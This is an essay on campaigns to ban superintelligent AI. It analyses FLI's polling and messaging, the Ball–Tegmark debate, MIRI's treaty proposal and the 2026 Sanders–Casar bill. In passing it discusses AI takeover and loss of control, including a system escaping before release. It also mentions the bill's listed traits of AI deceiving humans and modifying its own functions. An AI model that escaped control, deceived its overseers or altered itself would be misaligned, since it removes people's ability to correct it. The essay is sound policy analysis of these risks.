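The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, on the main question of how companies should develop superhuman AI, 64% wanted either none at all or none until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who chose "never" and 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", which FLI describes as support for the status quo. Asked separately about AI development in general, 73% supported a "slow, heavily regulated" approach and 12% opposed strong regulation.

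"95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", Tegmark said in Hardin's release, and he repeated the figure in the debate. He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100. But the other 95% includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, a few per cent who fit none of the firm's groups, and roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. That last group hasn't rejected a race, since ordinary competition between businesses is a large part of what drives the present one.

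Another result in the same poll gives further reason to doubt the 95% figure. Bryson Gillette also asked people whether they supported various approaches to advanced AI, including unrestricted development. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were nearly 6% of all respondents, more than the 5% from the main question. Tegmark would have had better evidence for saying that people who want to stop or wait outnumber those who want to go ahead by four to one, 64% to 16%.

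The firm showed people a list of particular harms and asked whether each was a good or bad reason not to develop the technology. It did not ask which they feared most. For superhuman AI, 66% called potential extinction a good reason, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. Concentrated power and the replacement of human decision-making each got 65%, systems improving beyond human intervention got 64%, and the transformation of society and its values got 61%. Neither this list nor the one for "expert-level" AI, which performs about as well as skilled professionals, included dignity. Mass unemployment appeared only on the expert-level list, where 61% called it a good reason.

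Given the margin of error, the top five are effectively tied. About 23% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, but some of them may have thought the danger far-fetched, and others may have misread the question. Among the people who knew most about AI, 79% called extinction a good reason, slightly more than for any other harm. So the poll provides no evidence that extinction was a weak argument that FLI needed to supplement with others.

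A YouGov survey from March 2025, which the Future of Life Institute cites on its results page, supports a broad list much better. In it, 74% of US adults were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, but only 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. At least half of those who worried about power therefore did not share the worry about extinction, and a campaign about extinction alone would have had little to offer them. FLI described these findings as similar to its own, although the two harms had come out level in its own poll. It did not present the YouGov findings as a reason for the preamble's list.

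### Where extinction appears in 2026

FLI's next major public text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, left out extinction. FLI announced it in March 2026, after starting a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human in February. In the preamble, which it signed in its own name, FLI warns of a "race to replace", in which machines replace people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. It also lists risks to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democracy, as well as to childhood, family, faith and community. The closest reference to extinction is a remark that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself.

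The declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, with one small change. The 2025 statement required scientific consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely and controllably, while the declaration requires only consensus that it "can" be. A company could meet the second requirement by showing that a safe method exists, even if nobody could be sure the company would use it.

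The choice of harms in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is easier to understand given its supporters, which include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unions have an interest in jobs, and family and church groups in children and faith. But ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence, also endorsed the declaration, even though it doesn't mention extinction.

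Tegmark was still talking about the breadth of the coalition that September. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Cirrone (2026) reported Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally reaching Washington, after a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference that featured both Sanders and Bannon.

Later that month, FLI's leaders spoke more about danger but still did not use the word "extinction". In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to a week of speeches at the United Nations by warning of "catastrophic risks" from uncontrollable AI and of "AI-driven dystopia and death". He wrote that parents were worried about their children's futures "and even their lives", moving from lesser harms to death as FLI had in 2025. Four days later, in *Statement*, FLI's policy director Brakel (2026) called for binding oversight and limits on recursive self-improvement,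 meaning AI that builds better AI. The only harm Brakel listed was a "race-to-replace".

In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opened with the warning that recursively self-improving AI would quickly become uncontrollable and "could cost millions of lives". Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, spoke of a threat to billions. The statement did not mention jobs, dignity or civil liberties.

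FLI does mention extinction, but it attributes the prediction to people at Anthropic. Tegmark accused the company's executives of warning in public that AI could cause human extinction within a decade while speeding up the work in private. FLI also quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Quoting Anthropic's own people was an effective way to accuse the company of hypocrisy, and it meant FLI didn't have to defend an estimate of its own. The change of emphasis may have more to do with the subject than with any new view of the harms, since self-improving AI bears much more directly on the problem of control than on the future of family life.

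## Does a broad list of harms make the case stronger or weaker?

In Shapira's debate, Dean Ball argued that a coalition with so many different worries would produce a bad regulator. AI models are useful for almost everything, so an agency that licensed them would need either a very narrow task or very wide authority, and Ball doubts that democratic politics would keep the task narrow. He thinks someone would eventually add a rule that a model must not cause job losses. Industries and professions that stood to lose from AI could then use the agency "as a cudgel" against technology that was good for the world.

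Ball illustrated this with two hypothetical votes. In the first, the law requires the Supreme Court to vote in public on each new frontier model, and the only question is whether the model is likely to take over the world. Ball wouldn't support that law, but the outcome wouldn't worry him. He expected all nine justices to find that a future model he called GPT-7, which does a lot of good but displaces some jobs, would not take over. In the second vote, a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders also considers whether the model would be good for the economy and whether it could eliminate jobs. That panel might block GPT-7 even if no panelist expected it to seize power.

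The panel could reject a model even if its members disagreed about why. Suppose two of nine members object to lost jobs, two to deepfakes and one to help for terrorists. The panel would reject the model by five votes to four, although no objection persuaded more than two people. FLI's signatories have very different motives, so they would make a panel rather like this. Ball asked Tegmark whether this kind of failure was a real danger. "I totally agree," Tegmark said, but he went straight on to describe the signatories' reasons and may only have been agreeing that they varied.

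Whether the panel is wrong to block a model over job losses depends on how many jobs are at stake. Ball mentioned a prediction that AI would eliminate five million American jobs in ten years, which he considered slow, since the economy creates and destroys millions every year. Blocking a very useful model over losses on that scale would probably be foolish. But FLI's preamble is about human work losing its value altogether, and a panel that blocked a model for that reason would be doing its job. Unfortunately, the same panel would have to judge both cases, and as Ball said, effects on the labour market are very hard to predict.

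Legislators have combined these harms in a single definition. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI risks defines an "adverse AI incident" to include major harm to labour markets, economic competition or civil liberties, as well as loss of control and AI systems that deceive their operators.

### Tegmark's replies

Ball also objected that a ban would have to define superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would cover systems people want. Tegmark answered that the law need not define it. Legislators could name the harms that society won't accept, and companies would have to show that their systems were safe enough before releasing them. He compared this to drug regulation. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped a drug that damaged babies'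 kidneys. Regulators ask companies to measure all the side effects, and independent experts weigh them against the benefits.

That comparison helps Ball more than Tegmark, because if a regulator weighs every side effect people might not want, lost jobs are an obvious one to include. Later in the debate, Tegmark named just two outcomes to ban, the overthrow of the US government and the making of bioweapons for terrorists, and called them "very easy to define". Later still, he said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement": before launching a system, a company must make a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the government.

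This rule would deal with Ball's stakeholder panel, because it raises nearly the same question as his Supreme Court. But it tests only control and leaves out most of FLI's preamble. A company could meet it with a system that made every worker in the country obsolete. The rule also wouldn't stop Aguirre's chief executive from clicking "yes" all day, since nobody has overthrown her. So Tegmark more or less concedes the point about what a regulator should test first, but not that the other harms are bad reasons for opposing superintelligence. He treated whether to have safety standards and what to put on the list as separate questions, and said only that he would start with the light requirement. That won't reassure Ball, because he fears what an agency would add later.

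The two tests also place the burden of proof differently. Ball's justices vote on whether a model is likely to take over, so a model that nobody understands would probably pass. Tegmark's rule requires the company to show that the model won't take over, so the same model could not be released. Since Tegmark thinks people would very probably lose control of an unregulated superintelligence, he presumably thinks no company could pass at present. His light requirement would then in effect ban the release of superintelligence but not its development, and an uncontrollable system might escape before it is released.

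Ball objected that regulators don't generally ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities approve turbine blades against technical standards and don't demand proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. But engineers can calculate this because they know a lot about how reactors fail. Nobody knows as much about superintelligence, so a company's estimate of the risk might not mean much.

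Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague. He compared it to the ban on child pornography, which people agreed they wanted before experts worked out how to define "child" and "pornography". He hoped that public agreement about superintelligence would give politicians a reason to start drafting. According to thezvi, Tegmark had already made the same argument about child labour, and Ball had replied that child labour is far easier to restrict.

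Tegmark is right that a campaign doesn't need a finished law, but his examples are a better defence of a vague ban than of a long list of harms. Opponents of child labour, for example, roughly agreed on what they opposed. People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction can both sign a call for prohibition, but they may disagree about what evidence would be enough to lift it.

Ball's first objection was to the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence was safe, and had little to do with the harms. He wrote at the launch that he would have stayed silent if FLI had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He argued in the debate that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would leave one specially approved group to do the work, perhaps as a global monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher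 who signed, was surprised, because he had imagined that FLI included the condition as a compromise to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball.

### The case for leading with extinction

The campaign group ControlAI puts extinction first. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with experts' warnings of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and reports support from more than 125 British lawmakers. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, titled one article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argued that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In September 2026, he wrote *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* for TIME, urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

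The best argument for this approach is that the remedy is so drastic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe what a prohibition like FLI's could involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed, and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms.

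Scher and colleagues admit that a ban would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They make an exception here because they think humanity could probably survive AI that caused mass unemployment, war or a police state, but might well not survive AI that took power permanently. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

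A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify by the other harms than by extinction. If the problem is unemployment, a critic can propose taxes, benefits or a slower introduction of AI at work. Someone worried about civil liberties might even oppose the ban, because enforcing it would require intelligence agencies to track chips around the world. A campaign that mentions only extinction doesn't have to explain why milder remedies for these other harms would be inadequate.

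A broad list can also attract support for a different remedy. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres, citing FLI's pause letter and the call in its superintelligence statement as grounds. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects such a domestic ban as "unilateral disarmament", because companies could find other ways to build superintelligence and foreign rivals could carry on. Stopping construction makes some sense as a way to gain leverage over technology companies on behalf of workers, but it does much less to prevent extinction.

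People who mainly fear extinction were still willing to sign FLI's broader statement. Zvi Mowshowitz signed because he thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and because he wanted the risk of losing control over the future to be very low. He didn't mention jobs or dignity among his reasons. He can be fussy about wording, and had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed.

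Nate Soares, MIRI's president and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also signed. Mowshowitz reports that Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". Mowshowitz doesn't report what Soares would have changed, so we can't tell whether it was the list of harms. Soares still leads with extinction when he chooses the words himself, as in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026).

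The two campaigns overlap a good deal. Aguirre and Mary Robinson have both endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Robinson spoke of dignity when she signed FLI's statement, but warned of "a runaway risk for people and planet" when she endorsed ControlAI's. Miotti appeared on FLI's podcast in an episode called *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues expect that some people will support a halt because of unemployment or misuse even if they don't worry about misaligned AI. So leading with extinction doesn't require anyone to reject the other reasons.

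### What the other harms add

The broad list helps most with people like Ball, who thinks a deadly AI takeover is extremely unlikely. An argument about extinction alone gives him very little reason to accept a ban with serious drawbacks. But he fears tyranny, and FLI's preamble at least mentions disempowerment and lost liberties. The preamble didn't persuade him, because he thinks regulation could make tyranny more likely.

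A list of harms strengthens a case more when the harms are independent. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing permanent tyranny and a 30% chance of causing extinction. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 51%. If they always happen together, it is still 30%. FLI's list is somewhere in between. Extinction, loss of control and much of what the preamble calls dignity depend on whether people could control a superintelligence, so someone who rejects Aguirre's argument about control has reason to doubt all three. Economic obsolescence and concentrated power could come from machines that do exactly what their owners want, so they are reasons for concern even for people who doubt extinction, though they may not justify prohibition.

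Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from nearer harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more.

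This is good evidence against the complaint, and it suggests that FLI could mention extinction without drawing attention away from jobs or civil liberties. But it doesn't show whether the preamble was well written. The experiments measured people's concerns about AI and didn't ask them to sign a call for prohibition. Hoes and Gilardi didn't compare a warning about extinction alone with a list that runs from obsolescence to extinction, or test whether a word like "dignity" makes a difference.

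### What happened when politicians drafted a ban

Less than a year after FLI's statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote a bill that tests both Ball's fears and Tegmark's hope that experts could settle the details later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders and Casar introduced it three weeks later.

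According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The summary's definition doesn't mention extinction. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the wording was "destruction or disempowerment" by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

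Neither part of the definition refers to jobs, civil liberties or dignity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that when Sanders presented the bill, he warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of threats to democratic institutions and the financial system. But he and Casar did not turn that whole list into tests for an AI system to pass. The board advising the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would consist of AI experts, unlike Ball's panel of unions and other stakeholders. However, the department would write its own safety rules later, and those could still include the kind of economic test that Ball fears.

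Ball's warning about definitions has held up much better. The bill's summary sets a much lower bar than FLI's statement, since a system need only match people across a broad range of tasks. A system could be banned while many people were still better at much of their work. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until the new department had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

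The bill goes further by listing six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that had even one of them. They include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. Most of these are warning signs of lost control or mass killing, and none is about unemployment as such.

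Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. In their September press release, the sponsors said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and that they "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

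This criticism is serious and awkward for Casar, who told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A supporter could reply that a ban on precursors has to apply before a system becomes dangerous, so it will inevitably cover some systems that have done no harm. But then the sponsors are asking for far more than FLI's signatories, who did not call for restrictions on ordinary AI tools.

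The overreach comes from the definitions of capabilities, and a campaign about extinction alone would have faced the same problem, because someone who feared extinction would also want to restrict hacking, weapons design and automated research. A ban based on capability would also protect people's jobs from superintelligence without mentioning jobs, because it would prevent superintelligence from being built. Tegmark's light requirement, by contrast, would leave most useful AI alone but do nothing about harms from a system that stayed under control.

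The bill won support from people who fear catastrophe. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban.

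Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republican votes.
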